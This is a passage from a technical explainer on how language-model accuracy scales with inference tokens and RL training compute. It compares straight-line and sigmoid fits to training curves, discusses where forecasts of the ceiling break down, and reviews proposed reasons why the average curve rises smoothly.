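Some of that growth comes from larger tasks rather than harder thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two effects. An agent that writes a large program uses more tokens than one that fixes a small bug, even if it thinks no more about each step. Extra tokens improve accuracy in the sense of the o1 chart only when the task stays the same. AISI's budget curves combine both effects, because a higher limit lets agents finish long tasks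 and also gives them more attempts at short ones.

### Where extra thinking stops helping

The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Some then got worse, replacing a good answer with a poorer one. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer by running something. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

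The two feedback conditions test this idea more directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model can run code for itself, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

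Models often stop producing new answers before they use up their token budget. The software ended a run once the model had given three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended this way. A larger budget would have changed little for those runs, although a different stopping rule or better prompting might have made a difference.

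Longer answers can also be less accurate than shorter ones. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses to AIME questions until one came in under a set length, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short responses, and to make mistakes and backtrack in long ones. If so, length did not cause the errors, and cutting the long responses short would not have made them correct. Gaining accuracy this way also takes a lot of compute, since the strictest limit required an average of 655 tries per accepted response.

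### What RL adds to long thinking

If extra tokens help only a model that can use them, part of RL's benefit should be a larger gain in accuracy from extra thinking. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to measure that part by comparing two Anthropic models. One was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the other was the earlier model known as Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was Sonnet 3.7's starting point before RL.

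Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote at several thinking budgets and drew a line through the points. He then used the line to estimate Sonnet 3.7's score at the length of Sonnet 3.6's answers. The gap between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. The remaining gain, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes with longer thinking.

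| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain with longer thinking | Share with longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens, so accuracy rose by about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited RL with about half the gain between the same two models, by comparing Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 when its thinking mode was off. Even then, as Ord points out, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much reasoning as Sonnet 3.6, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from extra length.

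Ord's split is fairer, though it covers only one pair of models and assumes that Sonnet 3.6 represents Sonnet 3.7's starting point. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model, the gain from RL at equal length is smaller than he found. A straight line also may not fit well near 0%, where the Mock AIME scores begin, but Ord reports that with S-shaped curves the gain at equal length is still well below the gain from longer thinking.

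His conclusion that most of the gain comes from longer thinking does not show that longer thinking would have helped without RL. RL taught the model to use those longer chains, and nobody in this comparison tested Sonnet 3.6 with thirty times as many tokens. If it had gained nothing from them, all 34 points on MATH level 5 would have depended on RL, and 28 of them on extra tokens as well. The split is therefore better evidence about who pays for the gain than about what caused it. The developer pays once for the 6 points, but the other 28 require someone to pay for extra tokens every time the model answers.

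Models can also learn to think at length without RL. The model in *s1* learned from 1,000 written examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues infer that pretraining had already given it the ability, which the examples only activated. Those examples came from another company's reasoning model, however, so the method depended on earlier work to produce such reasoning.

The effect of another tenfold increase in RL on the thinking curve is less clear. It could raise the whole curve, so that the model scores higher at every length, or make it steeper, so that each extra token raises the score more. Ord interprets the results on the ARC-AGI puzzles as showing that the slope usually stays the same from one model to the next. AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, which suggests a steeper curve. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RL, because successive models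 also differ in pretraining, data and tools.

The compute budget used in training also matters. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes gains from compute up to the most a model used on any one training task from gains beyond that amount, which he calls "compute extrapolation". He considers extrapolation the more recent kind and expects it to improve as laboratories get better at managing context and coordinating agents. Within the training range, a developer that wants a model to think usefully for longer must allow longer attempts during RL, as DeepSeek did when it doubled its length limit, and pay for the GPU time they take. If extrapolation works, the model can think usefully for longer than it did in any training attempt.

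## Straight line or S-curve: which formula fits

A straight line can describe only part of a model's RL training, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. To forecast the rest, researchers fit a sigmoid, which flattens at a ceiling. The two formulas often fit the same measurements about equally well but can give very different predictions of accuracy after the next tenfold increase in compute.

### The sigmoid and its straight middle

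Khatri and colleagues relate the score R to the RL compute C, which they measure in GPU-hours, by

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before RL and A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most that RL can add. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the score rises with compute. When B is 1, reaching 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10%, and when B is 2 it takes nine times as much. The constants are specific to one model trained on one set of problems.

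In an invented example, a model has R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours. At 1,000 hours, Cmid/C is 2, so the model has made a third of its possible gain of 0.30 and scores 0.40. The table compares the curve with its tangent at the midpoint. This tangent is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and rises by 0.17 for every tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
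|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.327 | 0.277 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| 2,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 4,000 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| 8,000 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| 20,000 | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| 200,000 | 0.597 | 0.795 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, the straight line and the S-curve differ by no more than 0.002, too little for an ordinary test to detect. At 200,000 hours, the line predicts a score of 0.80, while the curve has levelled off at 0.60.

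The slope of the sigmoid, in score gained per tenfold increase in compute, is

slope = 2.3 × (A − R0) × B × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of the total gain that the model has already made. Cheng and colleagues give the same expression for natural logarithms, without the factor of 2.3. The slope is greatest at q = 0.5. It falls to 64% of that maximum at q = 0.8 and to 36% at q = 0.9, so a run that stops near its midpoint contains hardly any sign of the bend.

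### Forecasting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether results early in training predict later results. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, they sampled 16 answers to each held-back problem and averaged the results. This average is the pass@1 score on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems.

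The ScaleRL recipe combines the best settings from many short experiments. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the score ceiling at 0.645, and the scores from the second half stayed close to the predicted curve. On Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000 hours.

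These forecasts began after the curves had started to flatten. According to the fitted constants (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the smaller model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. Scout went from 90% to 98%. A straight line with the steepest slope of the smaller model's curve would have added 29% of the total gain over that last doubling of compute, so the sigmoid was clearly the better formula for this part of the run. But the test shows only that a curve keeps flattening as predicted once it has started, not that anyone could have found the ceiling from the straight part.

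The choice of formula matters even after the bend. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which in this case would be

R(C) = A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. This curve flattens from the beginning and has no slow start. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the hours from 1,500 to 50,000, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. Far above Cmid the two formulas become almost identical, and the power law found the right ceiling when they fitted it only to hours 30,000 to 60,000. Their search for the best sigmoid considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. Its answer lay well inside that range, however, so the limits do not explain why it was stable.

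The researchers also left out the first 1,500 hours of most runs, roughly one pass through the training problems. Scores climb quickly during that pass and do not yet follow the sigmoid. For the longest run, fitting all 100,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.655, only 0.01 higher than without the early hours.

To measure the error in the fitted ceiling, the ScaleRL paper compares three training runs with identical settings. The ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the paper uses ±0.02 as a working margin. Three runs is a small sample. All of them used a stable recipe and continued until the curve had flattened, so the margin does not apply to a ceiling estimated earlier in a run.

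These runs also climbed over a short range of compute. B was between 1.65 and 1.92 for Scout and the basic version of ScaleRL, so going from 10% to 90% of the total gain took only 10 to 14 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 appears to rise steadily over a factor of 10,000. A single sigmoid with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 100% would need a B of about 0.4 to pass through Ord's readings of 26% and 88%. The difference may be because the chart joins several training runs, with a new model or recipe continuing the climb after an older one had begun to flatten. If so, its long straight line reflects the engineering between runs as well as the extra compute.

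### Recipes with different ceilings

The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of the two probabilities, and rounding errors distort that ratio. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both sides, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

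The loss function, which turns rewards into updates, had a similar effect. Under DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, a token in a correct attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen past a threshold. Changing that threshold changed the ceiling. CISPO, an alternative that limits the weight of such tokens but keeps them in the update, reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO.

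Other changes mainly affected speed. In a conventional set-up, the generating GPUs finish a whole batch and then wait for the updated model. ScaleRL sends them each update immediately, even midway through an attempt, which brought the model to a similar ceiling with less compute. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) attributes throughput more than four times that of a standard system to this technique combined with starting new questions as soon as a GPU is free. Idle GPUs still add to the GPU-hours, so B partly measures how well engineers keep the hardware busy.

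The fitted constants for the larger experiments show how settings trade speed against height.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, attempts up to about 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Attempts up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 512 attempts per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

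Allowing longer attempts raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but reaching the midpoint took more than four times as much compute. The fitted curves imply that at 10,000 GPU-hours, the model with the shorter limit had made 93% of its eventual gain and the one with the longer limit only 44%. A team that compared them at that point would have chosen the shorter limit, which eventually does worse. Training with large batches also started more slowly and finished higher.

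*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* recommends comparing recipes by lines fitted to early checkpoints. A line has no ceiling, so this comparison cannot show whether the recipe that improves faster early on will flatten first. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues write, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!"

Their own results make it harder to attribute the ceiling to any single choice. After assembling ScaleRL, they reversed one setting at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 hours. Nearly all reached the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin. Going back to DAPO mostly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it hurt Scout. The nine-point gain from better precision therefore came from fixing a weaker recipe, and an engineer could not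 expect the same gain in ScaleRL.

The study is also inconsistent about which settings affect the ceiling. In one experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling, yet the paper's summary lists the choice of training problems among the settings that mainly affect speed. The paper reports that the number of attempts per problem made no real difference, but the fitted ceilings for 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts range from 0.585 to 0.610. So a difference of two or three points between fitted ceilings is weak evidence that one recipe is better.

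A sigmoid also cannot predict that a run will fail. The recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 hours, and the study's own starting recipe after about 3,500, both as a growing share of attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. With 768 attempts per update, training usually broke down once that share reached 10% to 15%. ScaleRL kept it below 5% for more than 90% of training. This share is a better warning of collapse than the fitted curve, which shows no problem until the scores start to drop.

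Finally, the ceilings apply to the 1,000 held-out problems. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their held-out scores were still rising. The training data also matter, and Khatri and colleagues trained mainly on repeated passes through one set of mathematics problems. Interconnects notes that the study leaves open the effects of different data and starting models, and considers RL fits most useful for choosing between recipes. A company that keeps adding harder problems, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5, changes a condition that the formula holds fixed.

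### Both formulas on the same run

Cheng and colleagues tested both the line and the sigmoid. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, continued training to step 350 and compared the new scores with the predictions. Because responses grew longer during training, the full 350 steps took almost twice as many GPU-hours as the first 200.

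Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fit almost equally well. Both matched the average score across five benchmarks with an R² above 0.99, so each explained more than 99% of its variation. On individual benchmarks, R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The line fit slightly better in three of the ten cases, even with two adjustable constants to the sigmoid's three.

In the mathematics-only run, later scores followed the line more closely than the sigmoid, which had flattened too early. The run that included coding problems levelled off. The sigmoid fit its later scores better on MATH500, the AIME, a planning test called ACPBench and the five-benchmark average, while the line overestimated them by a growing margin.

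The model in the mathematics-and-code run scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME before RL and 46.2% at step 200. The constants fitted to this run's AIME scores show how fast the straight-line and S-curve predictions separate.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |

At 4,000 hours, roughly where the fitted data end, the sigmoid and the line are one point apart. Ten times as much compute would add two or three points according to the sigmoid and 22 according to the line.

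The run that flattened had the steeper slope on all five benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, its slope was about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, against 13 for the mathematics-only run. A high early slope may mean the model is improving quickly towards a nearby ceiling. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the slopes as descriptions of the fitted range, not as lasting rates of improvement.

Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had an easier task because their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, including some on subjects the model had not trained on, where progress depends on how well its new skills transfer. Individual benchmarks were also noisier than their average, so a good fit to the average is weak evidence that the formula fits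 any one of them.

Their experiment covers two runs of one model, and a doubling of compute is only 0.3 orders of magnitude. It still shows that neither formula always fits better. Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model of training, in which each is accurate only over a limited range.

The bend is easier to see when the measurements cover more of the climb. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) ran five models on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each and plotted the average of the best scores so far against the logarithm of working time. A sigmoid of the same form, with a starting score of zero, had a typical error of 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. This shows that good data can distinguish a line from an S-curve, but it does not settle which formula suits RL, because the horizontal axis is working time after training,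 not RL compute.

Even with these data, it is hard to tell which S-curve fits best. Three alternatives to the sigmoid had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. The formulas approach their ceilings at different speeds, so curves that fit equally well within the measured period can imply different final scores.

### Estimating a ceiling before the bend

Early in training, a later midpoint in the sigmoid can offset a higher ceiling. The invented model from the beginning of this section has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint at 2,000 hours. A model with a ceiling of 0.90 and a midpoint at 4,000 hours follows nearly the same curve at first, if both start at 0.30 and have B = 1.

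| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60 | Ceiling 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| 200 | 0.327 | 0.329 |
| 400 | 0.350 | 0.355 |
| 2,000 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 20,000 | 0.573 | 0.800 |
| 200,000 | 0.597 | 0.888 |

After 400 hours, the two models' scores are half a point apart, although their final scores will differ by 30 points. The early score depends almost entirely on the ratio of the possible gain to the midpoint, so doubling both barely changes it.

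The same thing happened in the fits by Cheng and colleagues. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, the best-fitting sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value they allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The run used only a few thousand GPU-hours, and the score rose from 29% to 35%. Those scores contain almost no information about where the curve levels off, so the fitted ceiling is meaningless.

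Changing the measure of compute also moved the ceiling. For the mathematics-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps, using the same scores. The two estimates agreed better on the 2024 AIME, at 46.6% and 45.8%, where the curve had bent more clearly. Refitting with a second measure of compute is therefore an easy way to check whether a ceiling is real, since an estimate that moves by ten points depends more on the formula than on the data.

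*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids the problem by not estimating most ceilings. Its researchers trained small models on chess, and because most of their RL runs ended before the scores levelled off, they used the straight line. They fitted sigmoids only to the 20-million-parameter models and estimated that doing the same for larger models would need about ten times as much RL compute per run.

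Fitting a straight line can also mislead when scores approach the maximum. On easy puzzles, the stronger chess models' curves flattened near the top score, which made the fitted slopes too low. The researchers therefore measured slopes only on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where no model was close to the maximum.

A run puts a firmer lower limit than upper limit on the ceiling. If a model has reliably scored 50%, its ceiling is at least 50%. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, found this asymmetry in a different kind of training, in which models learned from correct answers to predict the next step of a proof. They measured how many steps ahead a model could search without writing anything down, and fitted a curve that levels off. Repeatedly refitting the curve to resampled data gave a firm lower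 limit for the ceiling, but the upper limit remained loose for runs that were far from levelling off.

Stability checks help only if they remove enough of the curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid to the share of problems a model has solved so far. The fits stayed stable when the researchers removed the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and in one test the fitted ceiling varied by only about 1%. But removing the last 30% of a run shortens it by just 0.15 orders of magnitude. The researchers say that the true ceiling is unknowable and that curve fitting cannot replace long runs. A harder test would be to fit only the data up to the midpoint and see whether the ceiling stays the same.

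A formula can forecast accurately over a limited range without holding for all of training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports accurate predictions for agents that play the video game Craftax, but the best score achievable at each level of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The researchers also doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

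A short run can therefore measure the current slope, set a minimum for the ceiling and, if training stays stable, often predict the score at about twice the compute. While the slope is still constant, developers cannot tell from the run whether the curve will flatten after the next doubling or keep rising at the same rate for several more orders of magnitude. Once the slope has clearly fallen, a fitted sigmoid can locate the ceiling to within a few points, but by then the developer has already paid for the compute that produced most of the gain. In the two longest forecasts by Khatri and colleagues, at least nine-tenths of the total gain came before the forecast began.

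## Why the average curve is smooth

A fitted line or sigmoid describes how the average score rises during an RL run but doesn't explain why the rise is so steady. A model can go from failing a whole family of problems to solving nearly all of them within a few hundred training steps. Researchers have proposed several ways such uneven learning could add up to a smooth average, and more than one may apply in the same run.

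### Thresholds spread over many problems

Averaging alone can produce a straight line, even if the model improves abruptly on each problem. Suppose a hypothetical test has 100 problems, and the model always fails a problem until RL compute reaches that problem's threshold and always solves it afterwards. If the 100 thresholds are spread evenly on a log scale across five orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute over that range raises the score by 20 points.

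The result depends on how the thresholds are spaced. In the last column below, 30 of the thresholds lie between 1,000 and 3,160 units of compute, half an order of magnitude. The other 70 are spread evenly across the whole range.

| RL compute (units) | Evenly spaced thresholds | 30 thresholds close together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 14% |
| 100 | 40% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 42% |
| 3,160 | 70% | 79% |
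| 10,000 | 80% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

Where the thresholds cluster, the score rises by 37 points in half an order of magnitude of compute, compared with 7 points in any other half order. The slope at each level of compute equals the density of thresholds there. If the thresholds form a bell curve on the logarithmic axis (specifically, a logistic distribution), the average follows exactly the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted, and problems that no amount of compute would solve keep the ceiling below 100%. Averaging can therefore account for both formulas, but only if we assume a suitable spread of thresholds.

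Repeated sampling gives the clearest evidence that averages can behave this way, because there the threshold is easy to work out. A problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt usually takes about 1/p attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied an open family of models, Pythia, on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the pass@k formula predicts. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law. (Strictly, they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once success is common.)

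Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 10 attempts, a problem with a 50% success rate remains unsolved only 0.1% of the time, but the average failure rate across all problems is 1/11, or about 9%. After 100 attempts, the average is still about 1%, and almost all of that comes from problems with success rates below 5%, so the hardest problems determine the shape of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1).

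If the success rates are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1 in 100,000 up to 1, the average success rate rises in a nearly straight line through the middle of the range, by 20 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. This is like the invented test, but with 1/p as the threshold and a gentle S-curve in place of each sudden step. The result proves that an average can have a different shape from all of its parts. It doesn't show how the thresholds are spaced in an RL run, and RL changes the success rates themselves, while repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged.

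*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes a similar theory for pretraining, in which a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so does the average loss, even though the model acquires each skill abruptly. The theory worked on an artificial dataset built to have this structure. In natural text, the estimated frequencies roughly matched the prediction, but the measurement was imprecise, and the paper acknowledges that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

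*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that later work by Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, likewise says that average loss improves gradually while individual capabilities appear abruptly.

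The closest derivation of the sigmoid from averaging concerns agents that learn from feedback while they work on a long task. *EdgeBench* models each task as a network of small units of score, in which finishing a unit makes its neighbours available. The score rises unevenly when there are only a few units, but with very many it follows a logistic equation, growing in proportion to the finished share times the unfinished share. The average over many tasks then approaches the sigmoid. The proof assumes that the tasks have aligned midpoints and progress at similar speeds, whereas the invented test requires thresholds that lie far apart, so quite different underlying patterns can produce a smooth average.

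### Easier problems that bring harder ones within reach

In RL, practice on easy problems can make harder ones learnable, so a problem's compute threshold, treated as fixed so far, depends on what else is in the training data. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for problems whose difficulty is simply their number of steps. The model it studies can already carry out any single step but has to learn which step comes next, and it receives a reward only if the final result is correct.

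Apart from lucky guesses, the chance of solving a problem is roughly the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never solves a 45-step problem, so it learns almost nothing from it. It still learns from 5-step problems, and each improvement on those makes longer problems easier to solve. In the theory, the training signal from an L-step problem is proportional to d^L × (1 − d), where d is approximately the chance of getting a step right. The signal is tiny when the problem is far too hard and shrinks again once the model has mastered it.

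Steady progress requires that problems of one length start to give a training signal before problems of the previous length stop giving one. Huang and colleagues proved that this happens when each length in the training data is a moderate multiple of the one before. When the multiple is very large, the model learns to solve the shorter problems, makes almost no visible progress for a long time, and then learns to solve the longer ones quickly. In a small simulation, a model trained on lengths of 5, 15 and 45 steps progressed from one length to the next, but with lengths of 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

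They found the same contrast when they trained two open language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to multiply whole numbers. The smaller model's accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers, but rose above 90% within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers. They also trained the models on mixtures of lengths. When the gaps between lengths were small, each harder length began to improve soon after the one below it, and the models had some success even on the hardest. With large gaps, progress on the next length stalled for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero.

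These experiments support the idea that a smooth range of difficulties produces steady progress, though they don't show that the average is log-linear. They vary only problem length, and hard problems in mathematics or programming may also need rare skills that no easier problem teaches, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If the mechanism operates in large runs, some of the smoothness comes from how people choose the data. Cursor, for example, may have kept its curve from stalling by adding harder tasks as its model improved.

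### A shift towards strategies that work

A different explanation starts with what happens to a single problem. Cheng and colleagues model an answer in two stages: the model picks a strategy, then carries it out. For a counting puzzle, the strategies might be a formula and an exhaustive search. Some strategies are valid for the problem and others are not, so

chance of success = sum over valid strategies of (chance of picking the strategy × chance of then answering correctly)

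In this account, RL raises the score mainly by making the model pick valid strategies more often. To derive the scaling formulas, Cheng and colleagues assume that the second stage has already stopped improving, so that the model carries out every valid strategy equally well. Only the total probability of the valid strategies, u, still changes. When the penalty for moving away from the original model is very small, it follows

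rate of change of u = constant × [u × (1 − u)]²

The product u × (1 − u) appears twice, for different reasons. One is that RL trains the model by comparing successes with failures, and a problem supplies the most comparisons when u is near one half. The other is that a given training signal moves a probability least when it is close to 0 or 1. Progress therefore follows an S-shape, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. Improvement on a training problem carries over to a test problem in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two internally.

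Cheng and colleagues then prove that both the straight line and the sigmoid approximate the resulting scores. If u rises from a to b over a narrow fitted range, the error is at most proportional to (b − a)², so halving the range cuts the error limit to about a quarter. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this limit. The main text puts it below 1% for ranges up to 30 points wide, but the appendix calculates limits of 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line over a range from 65% to 95%. In other cases the sigmoid has the smaller limit, so the theory does not favour either formula in general.

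The equation assumes a much simpler setting than a real run: one training problem, training that proceeds as a continuous flow without sampling noise, and elapsed training time as a stand-in for compute. Under these assumptions, it implies a curve quite unlike a long straight line. The table shows how long u takes to reach three levels, in arbitrary time units.

| Valid strategies at the start | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
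|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 13 | 27 |
| 1% | 95 | 108 | 121 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,026 |

If the model rarely picks a valid strategy at first, it spends most of the run on a plateau and then improves suddenly. When u starts at 0.1%, its climb from 10% to 90% takes less than 3% of the total time. Even when u starts at 10%, reaching 60% takes only about 1.5 times as much compute as reaching 30%. The proof therefore justifies a straight line only over a short range of compute, but the line on OpenAI's first o1 chart covers a factor of 100.

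Combining this model with averaging could fill the gap. In the table, a valid strategy that is ten times rarer takes eight to nine times as long to reach 50%, and the factor approaches ten for still rarer strategies. If each of a benchmark's many problems followed the equation separately, and their starting probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their sudden rises would be spread evenly too, and the average would be close to a straight line. Cheng and colleagues do not prove this, since their scaling theorems cover only one training problem.

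Their evidence that RL changes the choice of strategy comes from 240 questions, which they asked a model 16 times each before RL and 16 times each after. Another language model sorted the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used binary search in eight responses, nested loops in six and a sorted list of positions in two. After RL, the model used binary search in all 16.

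About 13% of the responses after RL used a method that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those methods were not necessarily new, since a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time. The comparison supports the claim that RL shifts the model's preferences. It doesn't test the equation, because the equation describes how the model changes during training, and the comparison covers only the model before and after.

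### Longer attempts and a lower slope

Attempts tend to get longer during RL, so each training step uses more compute. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far. Step 1,000 then uses ten times as much compute as step 100, and total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in steps, it rises by only 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

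Ord worked this out in an online discussion of his essay on RL scaling. He had linked RL's low slope to how little a model learns from each attempt, since an attempt of thousands of tokens may receive a single right-or-wrong reward. A reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't lower the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain, the curve would shift four orders of magnitude to the right but have the same slope. To lower the slope, the inefficiency has to grow during the run, as it does when attempts get longer. The reader also generalised the calculation, showing that if attempt length grows as the number of training steps to the power k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

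Halving the slope is an extreme case, because attempts don't start at zero length. Ord read DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero as a steady rise in attempt length from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. On those figures, total tokens grow about 51-fold between step 800 and step 8,000, rather than 100-fold, and the average slope over that range is about 40% lower than it would be if length stayed constant.

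Cheng and colleagues provide a more direct check because they fitted the same scores against both steps and GPU-hours. In their mathematics-only run, the score on the 2024 AIME rose by 18 points for every tenfold increase in steps and by 13 points for every tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Across five benchmarks and two runs, the slope against GPU-hours was 22% to 31% lower than the slope against steps.

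The trend can stay log-linear even as attempts get longer. In those runs, the logarithm of GPU-hours rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of steps, so a score that follows a straight line against one roughly follows a straight line against the other. This doesn't explain why the score was log-linear in steps to begin with. It also leaves out that longer attempts often raise accuracy, which means a developer who kept them short to save compute could lose some of the gain.

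### Sudden learning on single families of problems

If averaging hides abrupt learning, experiments on narrow sets of problems should reveal it. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for it with DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems grouped into families. One group of families is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories so that no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In the HAS family, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

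An open model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the HAS test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL also failed, because a model that never succeeds receives no useful signal. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off while fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. But this training had moved the model close enough to a solution for the next stage to work. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete success, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

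Researchers call this pattern of a long plateau and a sudden rise "grokking". The rise looks even more abrupt on a logarithmic axis, because going from step 450 to step 550 would cover less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. Part of the suddenness may come from the strict scoring. A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts as a failure, so the model can get closer to a correct solution without raising its score.

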